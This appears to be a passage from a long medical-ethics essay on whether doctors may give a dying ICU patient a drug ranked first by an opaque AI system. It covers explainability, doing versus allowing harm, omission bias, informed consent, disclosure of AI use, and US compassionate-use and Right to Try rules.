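Chan argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment if they are to treat patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy. A patient who hears bad news without reasons may refuse to believe it and go untreated. A patient choosing between treatments needs advice from someone who understands why each is an option. Explanations can also help patients put up with side effects, and Chan cites evidence that patients follow treatment more closely when their doctors answer all their questions.

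Much of this does not apply to the woman in intensive care. Her diagnosis isn't in dispute, she has no recognised treatments to choose between, and nurses give her the drugs, so nobody needs to persuade her to keep taking them. Respect still matters, because she or her sister will ask why the doctors chose this drug. The doctors can reply that a computer ranked it first, that nobody knows why, and that they have checked certain things themselves. Chan quotes research which found that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits not knowing and promises to investigate than in one who brushes the question aside. His own evidence therefore suggests that admitting ignorance can be respectful.

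Chan makes an exception for patients in dire straits, whose doctors have usually failed to explain or treat the illness. He argues that such a patient has little to lose by giving up an explanation, and that the possible benefit significantly outweighs the damage to her care. He requires her informed consent and suggests that the other criteria could resemble those for experimental therapies.

With the exception, Chan's rule still applies to most patients but forbids very little. It would stop a doctor from switching a man whose blood pressure is under control to a drug that an opaque system preferred and nobody could check. But doctors rarely consider an untested drug for someone whose recognised treatment is working, and nearly all the patients for whom they do consider one are in dire straits, so the exception covers them.

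The exception also does not tell the doctors whether to give the drug. Chan's argument uses "little to lose" as an explanation, but the woman could still lose her 20% chance of survival, and her desperate situation does not make drug C any safer. All three drugs satisfy the dire-straits condition equally well, so doctors can distinguish between them only by using the criteria for experimental therapies to judge whether the likely benefits justify the risks. They would have to make that judgment whether a person or a computer suggested the drug.

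Like Chan, some others relax the demand for an explanation when the stakes are high. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* systematically reviews 44 publications on AI decision support systems (AI-DSS), of which 27 reject a general requirement of explainability and 17 support one. A few of them make the requirement depend on whether the system offers benefits that would otherwise be unavailable.

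### A colleague's hunch

Suppose an experienced colleague reads the woman's notes and says he would try drug A. He says he cannot explain why, but patients like her give him that feeling. Now suppose instead that he never saw the notes and the system ranked drug A first. The drug, the patient and the published evidence are the same in both cases. If her doctors would act on the hunch but not on the ranking, they need a reason for the difference.

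In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues suggested that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hendrik Kempt, Jan-Christoph Heilinger and Saskia Nagel made a related argument about medicine in 2022. They argued that because medicine accepts that doctors rely on rules of thumb and work with limited time and knowledge, the standard of explainability for an AI system should reflect how doctors actually decide, rather than an ideal diagnosis. By that standard, the AI system's recommendation is no worse than a doctor's hunch, since neither comes with reasons.

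The colleague might deserve more trust because he is accountable. If his advice kills the woman, a review panel can question him, and knowing this should make him more careful. Nobody can discipline the AI system, but the hospital that bought it and the company that built it can be held accountable for it. In both cases the treating doctors write the prescription and are responsible for checking the suggestion. Accountability is a reason to trust the colleague somewhat more if it improves his advice. But if the system's drug were just as likely to help the woman, the lack of an adviser to blame would be a poor reason to deny it to her.

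He can also answer questions, though people are often wrong about why they made a decision. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

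Peters still thinks that human reasons have an advantage, because people who give a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. Suppose the colleague, when pressed, says the woman's rash reminds him of a disease that drug A treats. If a biopsy rules out that disease, he will probably withdraw his suggestion. A post-hoc explanation of the ranking might mention the same rash, but the system could still rank drug A first after the biopsy. If the system uses information about individual patients, the doctors can recover part of this advantage by changing one test result at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes.

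A doctor's colleague and an AI system may also err in different ways. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that people are as opaque as machines but denies that the same standard should therefore apply to both. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and similar from person to person. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so their mistakes can take unexpected forms. Hill is mainly concerned with discrimination and catastrophic risks, but his point also applies to drug A. Doctors know that a colleague may overrate whatever worked for his last patient, and they can allow for it. They are less likely to suspect that a system favours tablets because patients who could swallow them tended to survive.

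The colleague also chooses from fewer drugs. He may have considered 30 that he knows well, whereas the system chose from about 4,000, so its top choice is more likely to have come first by chance. But the system might find a drug he has never heard of. Hill accepts that the difference between the colleague and the system could disappear if people had observed the system for long enough to find its processes as predictable as a person's.

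The last difference is scale, because one flaw in the system can affect many patients. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to track how patients do on the treatments it recommends, and to stop using the system if those patients do badly. But giving similar advice to other patients does not lower the woman's chance of benefiting from drug A.

These differences may justify giving the colleague's hunch better odds than the AI's ranking, perhaps much better if the colleague has often been right before, but they don't justify refusing the ranking however good its odds are. If the doctors allowed for these differences and still thought the two suggestions equally likely to help the patient, accepting one and refusing the other would be a double standard that denied her a chance of being helped.

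### The charge of "lethal prejudice"

London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", and refusing in those circumstances would deserve the same description. Many doctors who refuse drug A would not deserve it, because they would have no record of the system's past suggestions and so would not knowingly be giving up more accurate advice. London also accepted a less accurate system if its other benefits to patients made up for the lost accuracy.

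Hatherley and colleagues reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice. They point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. Researchers have observed it most often when users are experts in the subject, have seen the system make even a minor mistake, or find it opaque. Patients may therefore do better with a less accurate system that doctors will use than with a more accurate one that they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable systems can often be as accurate as opaque ones.

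They say that designers may have to accommodate doctors' preference for interpretable systems even if it is only a prejudice. This makes sense for a designer, who cannot change how doctors feel and has to plan around it. But the woman's doctors would be acting on their own reluctance. If they told her sister that they were refusing drug A because doctors tend to distrust opaque systems, she could fairly ask whether the distrust was justified in this case. Patients may not share this distrust, either. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

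### Doing harm and allowing it

Refusing can also seem safer because if the woman dies from drug A, her doctors will have killed her, whereas if they withhold it and she dies, the disease will have killed her. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

Philippa Foot illustrated the distinction between killing and letting die with a driver who is hurrying to rescue five people. She thought he may drive past one other person who will die without his help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though five people live and one dies in either case. James Rachels denied that the distinction matters in itself. He imagined two men whom few people would judge very differently. One drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and the other comes to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches.

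The distinction could change the decision about drug A. Suppose the doctors have a convincing explanation, so the drug has about a 7.4% chance of working, and 1,000 patients like the woman could take it. On the earlier figures, giving it to all of them would save about 30 and kill about 19 who would have lived without it. Anyone who counted a death they caused as twice as bad as a death they failed to prevent would withhold the drug.

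Counting the deaths that way would be a mistake here. Foot's driver would be killing one person for the benefit of others, and that person would have an obvious complaint. The 1,000 patients, however, would be taking a risk for their own benefit. Nobody knows beforehand who will be among the 30 or the 19, and each patient has a slightly better chance of living with the drug than without it. Surgeons operate on similar terms. The distinction matters again if the patient has refused the drug, because giving someone a dangerous drug against her will wrongs her in a way that failing to offer it does not.

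Some people would say that a doctor who withholds an unproven drug declines to run an experiment and does not allow a death. This view has some merit. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer could almost certainly have saved him, whereas drug A, if it has a 7.4% chance of working, has only about a 3% chance of turning the woman's death into survival. For drug C the chance is about 0.4%, and the drug is far more likely to kill her than to save her. So if she dies without the drug, it probably would not have saved her, though nobody will ever know for certain.

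But the word "experiment" describes how little the doctors know, and they might still be giving the drug entirely for her sake. Once a convincing explanation or a blood test supports drug A, refusing it takes away a chance worth having, so the doctors need a reason to refuse, though a weaker one than the lifeguard would need. They need no such reason to refuse drug C, because it would lower her odds.

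### Omission bias

People may also be biased in favour of doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept for their own child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, but most participants wanted a rate well below 9. The average among these participants was about 5.

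Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned the result in 2003, after finding little sign of the bias when they changed how participants gave their answers. Baron and Ritov then found it again in new experiments, though not in everyone. Evidence about moral judgement is firmer. In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated another classic experiment with 313 participants, who rated harm through action as more immoral than the same harm through inaction. A 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman found a moderate effect overall (0.45 standard deviations), with some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for blame than for decisions.

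The effect on blame helps explain why giving drug A is riskier for the doctors themselves than withholding it. Whether the bias would change what they do is less certain, because these experiments mostly tested members of the public in invented situations, and doctors have professional habits, including overtreating patients.

The doctors could check their reasoning by imagining that the woman was already taking drug A for arthritis when she fell ill. If they would let her continue because it might be helping, they should ask why they are unwilling to start it. One good reason could be that years of taking the drug would have shown that she tolerates it. If they can't find a reason like that, their reluctance probably has more to do with having to start a treatment than with the drug itself.

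### Different people can refuse, for different reasons

The simplest way for the doctors to withhold the drug is never to mention it to the patient. They need no special reason to leave out most of the 4,000 drugs, since they couldn't discuss them all and most would be useless to her. It is harder to defend not telling her about a drug they have seriously considered. When drug A is close to its break-even probability, the decision may depend on how much she minds the side effects, and they can't know that without asking her. If they say nothing, she also loses the chance to ask another doctor about it.

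Refusing a request leaves her that chance, but the doctors must give a reason. "It would probably shorten your life" is a good reason for refusing drug C. "We don't know how the computer chose it" is an incomplete reason for refusing drug A, because her sister could reasonably reply that the doctors know a good deal about drug A and should say what they think of it. A doctor who remains unwilling can help the family get a second opinion if another doctor can see her in time.

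Unlike the woman's doctor, the company that makes drug B has not taken on a duty to do whatever is best for her. It may refuse to supply the drug because it has only enough for its trial, or because it fears that patients will stop joining the trial if they can get the drug outside it. Both reasons concern other patients, and they would be just as strong if a person had recommended the drug. A company that has plenty of the drug and no trial to protect has less excuse, but it could still decline because it has been given only a bare ranking, which is not much evidence that the drug might help with her disease.

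A state that forbids the drug needs the strongest justification, because the ban binds patients who understand the risk, doctors who have good grounds for accepting it, and people whose circumstances officials have never considered. US courts have declined to recognise a constitutional right to unapproved drugs, but a constitutional law can still wrong some of the people it affects. A state can justify some restrictions by the need to stop sellers exploiting dying patients, to protect patients who cannot judge the odds for themselves, and to preserve the trials that everyone relies on. Those reasons support checks on drug B and a near-total bar on drug C. They are much weaker for drug A, which any doctor may already prescribe. If the state banned prescribing it whenever an opaque system had suggested it, the woman's doctors could give her drug A on a colleague's hunch but not on the computer's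 suggestion, even after a blood test had supported that suggestion.

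## Consent when nobody can explain the recommendation

Even if nobody forbids drug A and the woman's doctors want to give it, they need consent from her, or from her sister on her behalf. Standard accounts of informed consent, such as the one in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, can be summarized as four requirements: capacity, information, understanding and voluntariness.

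A patient has capacity if she can understand the facts, see that they apply to her, weigh them and state a choice. Doctors assess capacity separately for each decision. During an hour of lighter sedation, the woman might be able to say that she trusts her sister to decide but be unable to compare the risks of two drugs.

She or her sister must also receive and understand the relevant information, including what the drug is, what it might do to the patient and what will happen without it. If her sister thinks "untested" means "new and better", she has not understood the information. Finally, nobody may force or manipulate the choice. Having only bad options does not make a choice involuntary, but a doctor would be applying improper pressure by hinting that the woman would get less attention if her sister refused.

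The system's opacity affects consent only by limiting what the doctors can tell the patient. It does not affect her capacity to decide or her freedom from pressure.

### Explaining the drug and explaining the choice

The doctors can explain how they would give drug A, what it does to patients with other diseases, and that nobody has tested it for the patient's disease. They can't explain why the system ranked it first.

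Some writers think consent needs both explanations. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* discusses women with DCIS, an early breast abnormality, who must choose between surgery and monitoring. It argues that if an AI tool helps with that choice, the patient and her doctor need to know how and why the tool made its recommendation. Amann and colleagues ask for less, but they think a doctor using an opaque system should at least be able to say what goes into it, what comes out and how it learned from examples. The woman's doctors could probably explain this with help from the system's makers.

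*Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues instead that patients care about how a treatment will affect their well-being and autonomy, and much less about how it produces those effects. The paper compares this to judging a hammer by the job someone does with it. But like London, it relies on clinical trials to justify unexplained treatments, and no trial has tested drug A for this disease.

To consent to drug A, the woman needs the first kind of explanation, because she would be agreeing to take the drug and bear its effects. From the second kind, she needs to know only that nobody knows why the system chose the drug, because that affects how much weight the ranking deserves. Doctors can tell her this in full. People who join the first trial of a new drug also consent without anyone knowing whether it works, and their consent is valid if they understand that.

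### Whose values are in the ranking?

An AI system's ranking of treatments can contain a judgement about what patients should want. McDougall's example in *Computer knows best?* (2019) is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments using figures for disease-free survival. McDougall describes this as putting length of life first, although a treatment can delay a cancer's return without extending anyone's life. A patient who would rather feel well than live longer might want a different order. She could still discuss the list with her doctor, but McDougall thinks this comes too late, because the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" systems that ask patients about their goals first.

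The woman's system has the same problem, though less obviously. It learned from drugs that "work", and somebody decided what that meant. If it meant lowering a marker of inflammation, the system might rank a drug that did so above one more likely to help her recover enough to go home. Her doctors can ask the makers what they counted as success, even if nobody can explain why the system ranked a particular drug as it did.

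Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that patients need to know more than the system's goal. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but an opaque system recommends palliative care. The doctor knows that the system aims for the most quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. That goal seems to conflict with what Alice wants. But the system may have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months, or that it would cause more suffering than she would accept, so Alice can't tell whether the recommendation is wrong for her.

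Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that the patient should be able to see why it does. Suppose a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years says, "Trust me", and correctly picks the option that suits her best. She has good reason to believe him, but she can't see why it suits her, so he has still taken the decision away from her. Muralidharan and colleagues think a doctor who simply defers to an opaque system does the same thing, and they call this machine paternalism.

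They propose that a second AI system offer reasons for the recommendation, whether or not the first system used them, instead of revealing how the first system works. As the badminton example showed, a faithful account of its workings may not help a patient decide. The doctor would check the reasons against the medical facts, and the patient would check them against her values. If Alice learned that chemotherapy would give her six months with moderate discomfort, she could reply that this was exactly what she wanted. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) extend the argument to fairness, trust and people's ability to contest a decision.

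This is a good account of what Alice needs. Doctors know roughly what chemotherapy does to patients like her, so a second system would have facts to work with. But nobody knows what drug A does to patients with the same disease as the woman in intensive care, and a persuasive explanation would not change that. Her doctors can still ask what she would accept in return for a small and uncertain chance of benefit, and use her answer to estimate the burden of treatment in the break-even calculation.

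Muralidharan and colleagues also say that a doctor who assesses an opaque recommendation using only what he already knows is in effect ignoring the AI. That may be true when the AI chooses between two familiar treatments, but not in the case of drug A, which the doctors would never have considered if the system had not named it.

### Must the doctors say that a computer chose it?

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects the view, held by many ethicists, that doctors must always tell patients when they have used AI. He asks whether a doctor who says nothing does wrong, not whether disclosure would be better. He answers four arguments for disclosure, but considers only systems that assist a doctor's decision. His answers are less convincing when the system is the only source of the proposed treatment.

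According to the argument from risk, patients deserve a warning because AI systems can fail in new hospitals, treat some groups of patients worse than others or be hit by cyberattacks. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix an unreliable system or stop using it, and that a warning shifts responsibility onto the patient. Doctors also don't warn patients about their own unconscious biases. This reply is persuasive for routine software, but before the woman takes drug A, nobody can remove the risk that it is a bad suggestion, and she is the one who would suffer if it were.

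Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse any use of AI in their diagnosis or treatment planning, because patients can have rational concerns about its effect on society, such as AI taking control of important institutions. Hatherley answers that this right would let patients refuse almost any practice that worried them, and that hospitals would have to keep duplicate equipment without AI. The woman's refusal would require no duplicate equipment, just the care she already receives. Still, the proposed right adds little in her case, because she may already refuse drug A for any reason. If she would refuse because she does not want a machine choosing her drugs, she can act on that reason only if somebody tells her that an AI recommended drug A.

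The third argument is that the use of AI is "material", meaning relevant enough to the patient's decision that leaving it out would undermine her consent. Jessica Findley and colleagues think it probably is, since many patients would change their minds if they knew. Hatherley objects that patients' reactions can't settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds on learning that their doctor was gay, but he would have no duty to tell them. Hatherley also cites the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's point that doctors draw on vague memories of lectures and on their last 30 patients without listing these influences.

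That comparison fails in the woman's case because a half-remembered lecture is one influence among many, whereas the ranking may be the only reason to give her drug A. Hatherley adds that a reasonable patient would not share the irrational distrust that people often show towards algorithms. But it is rational to be wary of a system with no record of successful suggestions.

The last argument is that opaque systems threaten patients' autonomy by bringing in hidden values and leaving doctors unable to answer questions. Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too. And if a doctor can say only that the AI recommended a treatment, disclosing its use does not give the doctor a better answer. Hatherley thinks the real fault is that the system played too large a part in the decision. In the woman's case it has played a very large part, because nobody else had a suggestion. If her doctors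 offered drug A without mentioning this, her sister would naturally assume they had a medical reason for choosing it, a false belief they could correct in one sentence.

So Hatherley may be right that doctors have no general duty to disclose their use of AI, but the woman's doctors may still have a duty to tell her about it because the evidence for drug A is weak. If the only reason to try the drug were a colleague's hunch, they should tell her that too. Mentioning the system would matter less if a blood test and a specialist both supported the drug, since the system would then be little more than how the doctors found it.

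Hatherley also warns that doctors and companies could use disclosure to avoid blame. Telling the family that an AI system recommended the drug does not make them responsible for the result or excuse the doctors from checking the recommendation.

### Sedation, surrogates and hope

Because the woman is sedated most of the time, her sister will probably decide. A surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody can tell, what is best for her. This is difficult even for close relatives, because few people have told their families how they feel about untested drugs. The doctors may get a better answer by asking what the woman has said about long illnesses, machines and taking risks.

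Hope can also distort what a family understands. People who join trials may confuse research with ordinary care designed around their needs, a mistake called therapeutic misconception. A participant might think the researchers chose her dose to suit her, when the trial's plan set the same dose for everyone.

If the doctors give drug A outside a trial, they are trying to help this patient, and her sister would be right to think so. But the sister could still badly overestimate the drug's chance of working. The computer's role might make this worse, because "it searched 4,000 drugs and chose this one for her" sounds like precise, personal medicine. The doctors can check by asking the sister to explain in her own words how likely the drug is to help and what they don't know about it. This takes a few minutes, so there is time for it even when the decision is due within hours.

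### When US rules allow treatment without consent

If the woman had no sister and could not be woken, her doctors might have to decide without anyone's consent. US law allows this in narrow circumstances.

In ordinary medical care, doctors may treat a patient who cannot consent if waiting would endanger her, they cannot reach anyone with authority to decide for her, and they have no reason to think she would refuse. The courts developed this exception for treatment that nearly everyone would want, such as a transfusion for someone bleeding to death. It applies much less clearly to an untested use of drug A.

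For an investigational drug such as drug B, FDA regulations require the doctor responsible and a second, uninvolved doctor to certify four things in writing:

- the patient's life is in danger and she needs the drug
- she cannot communicate or give valid consent
- there is no time to get consent from her legal representative
- no approved or generally recognised treatment offers an equal or better chance of saving her life

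If there is no time to find a second doctor, the first may go ahead but must get an independent doctor's review within five working days. The exception removes only the need for consent, so the doctors still need permission to use the drug. The last condition also requires them to compare the drug's chances with those of other treatments, and a ranking alone gives them little basis for doing so.

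A separate rule covers emergency research, such as a trial in patients whose hearts have stopped. The available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the patients must be too ill to consent, and the researchers must have to act before they could reach a representative. Animal studies and other evidence must support the prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place and publicise it beforehand. A hospital could not use this rule to try an AI system's recommendation on one patient, because the rule applies to planned studies.

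Neither FDA exception would cover the woman while her sister is at the bedside and the doctors have hours to talk to her.

### What people say they want

The public seems less worried about opacity than many ethicists. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from experts and debating. The jurors chose between three systems for each of four uses. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and system C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

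| Use | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror said of the kidney system, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors wanted explanations more for recruitment and criminal justice than for health, partly so that people could learn from a decision or challenge it. The choice of witnesses may have contributed to this difference, because a patient waiting for a kidney testified in the health sessions, while people who would use the systems testified in the others.

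*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. Participants thought interpretability was important when they did not have to give anything up for it. A representative US sample rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average across a range of uses, with higher ratings when more was at stake. In another study, 1,344 Americans used a slider with a completely accurate but unexplained system at one end and a completely explained but inaccurate one at the other. On average, they leaned modestly towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and slightly more when the stakes were high. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes may have made it more appealing.

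The jurors and the slider users gave up an explanation in return for accuracy that the researchers had guaranteed. Nobody can give the woman that guarantee, because her system has no record of accuracy on untested drugs. The results suggest that many patients would not refuse drug A merely because the system is opaque, but they are not evidence that those patients would accept it on the ranking alone.

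### What the doctor could truthfully say

Suppose the blood test described earlier was positive, which on the invented figures would raise the woman's chance of survival from 20% to about 25% if she took drug A. Her doctor might say this to her sister:

> "With the care your sister is getting now, we think about 20 in 100 people as ill as she is would survive. There is one more drug we could try. Doctors use it a lot for another disease, so we know its usual side effects, and infection is the one that worries us most. Nobody has tested it in people with her illness. A computer program picked it out of about 4,000 drugs, and we can't find out why. We don't know how often the program's suggestions are right. We took this one seriously because a blood test suggests the drug might act on her disease. Our best guess is that if 100 people like her took it, about seven would live because of the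 drug and about two would die because of it. For the rest, it wouldn't change whether they lived or died. Those numbers are rough, and we could be wrong. We think it's worth trying, and we're responsible for that advice. If you say no, she'll still get all the care she's getting now. What do you think she would say about taking a chance like this, and about possibly spending more days on the machines?"

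## What compassionate-use and experimental-treatment rules require

If the sister says yes, the doctors can start drug A as soon as the hospital agrees. For drug B or C, they would also need permission from others. Regulators, courts and international bodies have set conditions for giving unproven treatments to patients who have run out of recognised ones. These conditions show how much evidence, and what kind, they thought a dying patient's doctors should have, though most of them were not thinking of opaque AI systems.

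### Off-label prescribing

The FDA does not approve or forbid individual off-label prescriptions, but it advises doctors to know the drug well, to base its use on "firm scientific rationale and on sound medical evidence", and to keep records of its effects. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, expects a doctor who prescribes outside a medicine's licence to have enough evidence or experience to show that the medicine is safe and works.

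Read strictly, these standards would rule out drug A, because nobody has used it for the woman's disease. They would also rule out much of what specialists already do for patients with rare diseases. A more reasonable reading lets the evidence come from laboratory work or from related diseases, as it did for the Canadian surgeon who took adalimumab. Drug A would then pass if a blood test and a specialist supported it. On the ranking alone it would fail, because "the computer put it first" is not a scientific rationale. (If the system had a good record with untested drugs, the ranking would at least count as medical evidence.)

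So the route with the least outside supervision has some of the strongest wording about reasons. The FDA can set a high standard here because it doesn't refuse anyone who fails to meet it.

### Expanded access in the United States

Drug B has no approved use, so the doctors would have to apply for expanded access. Before 1987, US patients received investigational drugs as treatment through informal arrangements. In 1987 the FDA wrote rules for supplying these drugs to large groups of patients, with a provision for emergencies. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009) replaced those rules with the current ones.

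When a doctor wants a drug for one patient, the doctor and the agency each have something to decide, as FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) explains. The doctor must determine that the probable risk from the drug is no greater than the probable risk from the disease. The FDA must determine that:

- the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative
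- the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable for someone with that disease
- supplying the drug will not interfere with its development
- the patient cannot get the drug through a trial or another access programme

The doctor's test compares the risk of the treatment with the risk of the disease and leaves out the benefit, so it is easy to pass when the patient is very ill. Even an infusion of salt water, which would do nothing for the disease, would pass. The woman's disease has an 80% chance of killing her. On the invented figures, of every 100 patients like her, drug C would kill about 10 who would otherwise have lived. Her doctor could truthfully certify that drug C is less dangerous than the disease, even though it would nearly halve her chance of survival.

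The FDA's decision therefore depends mostly on its comparison of potential benefit with potential risk, and the regulation sets no minimum amount of evidence for that comparison. When the agency proposed the current rules in 2006, it said that for a patient in immediate danger of death it would ordinarily accept completed Phase 1 testing and preliminary evidence that the drug might be effective. If there was no relevant experience with the drug in patients, the evidence of potential benefit could come from laboratory and animal data or from how the drug works.

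The application must also give a rationale for using the drug. Under the regulation, this mainly means describing the other treatments and saying why the doctor prefers this one, so she does not have to explain how she came to think of the drug.

Drug B has passed Phase 1, but only in healthy volunteers. If a positive blood test also supported using it, the FDA might well allow the treatment. An application with only the AI's ranking would include no evidence that the drug works and no explanation of how it might help, so the agency would have good grounds to refuse.

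No rule absolutely bars drug C. But the application would need enough toxicity data to conclude that the proposed dose is reasonably safe, and details of how the drug would be made. Doctors normally meet these requirements by getting the company's permission to refer to the file it already has with the FDA. If drug C has no file, her doctor would have to produce all this herself and could not do so in a few days.

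Paperwork would be a much smaller obstacle for drug B. The FDA estimates that the form for a single patient takes 45 minutes. If the patient needs treatment within hours, an FDA official can authorise it by telephone. The doctor then has five working days to tell the ethics committee and 15 to send the written application. In less urgent cases, the committee's chair can agree on its behalf. Treatment in those cases can start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency allows it.

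The same guidance describes a situation like the woman's. The FDA may have confidential information from a drug's maker that it usually cannot share, so it can refuse a drug that the doctor thinks is worth trying without being able to explain fully why. The FDA deserves more trust than the ranking, since its reviewers have seen real safety data and must answer for their decisions. Still, US law already lets a decision about a dying patient rest on reasons that her doctor cannot inspect, as long as someone accountable has inspected them.

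### How often patients get the drug

Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA reported in 2016 that the agency's drug centre had received nearly 11,000 compassionate-use requests over ten years, most of them for single patients, and had allowed 99.7% to proceed. The agency has also said that it makes meaningful changes to about one request in ten to make the treatment safer.

These figures make access look easier than it is, because doctors normally apply to the FDA only after the company has agreed to supply the drug. The FDA cannot force a company to agree. Companies must publish their policies on requests for access, but they do not have to publish how many they refuse, so nobody knows what share of all patients who ask for a drug receive it.

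In 2014 a small company, Chimerix, declined to supply its antiviral drug brincidofovir to Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with a dangerous infection. After a public campaign, it arranged a small trial with the FDA and made him the first patient. Companies often refuse such requests because of the cost, fear of lawsuits or the risk that a bad outcome will complicate approval, according to Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?*, an opinion article from May 2026. HealthDay's *New FDA Proposal Aims to Help Patients With Hard-to-Treat Diseases* (2026) points out that companies have little financial reason to agree, since compassionate use does not let them profit from the treatment.

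The drugs that companies do agree to supply often have far more evidence behind them than drug B. In May 2026, for example, Revolution Medicines had an expanded-access programme for daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer. The drug blocks RAS proteins, and more than 90% of pancreatic cancers carry a mutation in a RAS gene. In early trials, tumours shrank substantially in about three in ten patients with pancreatic cancer whose previous treatment had failed, and the company had gone on to compare the drug with chemotherapy in a randomised Phase 3 trial.

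Daraxonrasib is at the strong end of the range. The FDA allows widespread access only if a drug is in a controlled trial designed to support its approval for that use, or has completed its trials. Single-patient requests can rest on much less evidence, but even those usually concern a drug that somebody has chosen to develop for the patient's disease or a similar one. Only the AI system has connected drug B with the woman's disease.

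### A right to try

Some patients' families have argued that the government should not be able to refuse access to experimental drugs. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after failing to get an experimental drug. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the FDA, claiming that terminally ill adults with no approved options have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have completed Phase 1 trials.

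A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed with the Alliance in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* in 2007. Judge Thomas Griffith wrote for the majority that the country's history and traditions contained no right of access to experimental drugs. The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its restrictions, and the unknown dangers of such drugs provided one. The majority said that anyone who wanted a different balance between access and safety could ask Congress for it.

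Judge Judith Rogers, joined by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg, dissented. She thought the majority had described the right too narrowly. In her view, the case concerned a person's right to try to save her own life, which the law had long protected through self-defence, the defence of necessity and the rule against interfering with a rescue. On that view, the government would need a compelling reason to restrict that right.

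Even the dissent would not have helped the woman get drug C, because the Alliance claimed a right only to drugs that had completed Phase 1. The dissent's reasoning fits drug B better, though not perfectly. The law of self-defence generally protects people who reasonably believe their actions will save them, and a doctor who has only an unexplained ranking has little basis for that belief.

Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, a patient qualifies for an unapproved drug if she has a life-threatening disease, has exhausted approved treatments, cannot join a trial of the drug and gives written consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*. A representative such as her sister can consent for her. A doctor must certify that she has no other options, and the manufacturer cannot pay the doctor for doing so. The manufacturer must agree to supply the drug,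 but the doctor does not need permission from the FDA or an ethics committee.

The conditions in FDA's *Right to Try* are stricter than people often suggest when they summarise the Act as opening up any drug that has completed Phase 1. The drug must have no approved use, which excludes drug A. Its maker must be actively developing it, and it must be awaiting an approval decision or be in a trial meant to supply the main evidence of effectiveness for approval. Drug B's first safety trial alone would not qualify it, and drug C would not qualify at all.

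However, the Act does not require anyone to have a reason to think the drug will help with the patient's disease. If drug B were in a late trial for asthma, the woman's doctor could give it to her solely because of the ranking, as long as the company agreed.

Companies have seldom agreed to provide drugs under the Act. Reason reports that patients received only 12 drugs under it from 2018 to 2022 and a few more each year since, though the number of patients may be higher. One ALS patient named in the law could not get treatment because companies declined to provide it. The article argues that regulators should not be able to block access at all, but it accepts the critics' point that the FDA was never the only barrier. The agency already allowed nearly every request it received, so removing its review could not have given many more patients access.

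### International ethics: Helsinki and WHO

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of research ethics, has one paragraph on doctors who use an unproven intervention to treat a single patient. Since the October 2024 revision, that paragraph has applied when approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient cannot join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the possible risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. She must also avoid compromising trials and share what she learns when appropriate. Researchers should then study the treatment properly.

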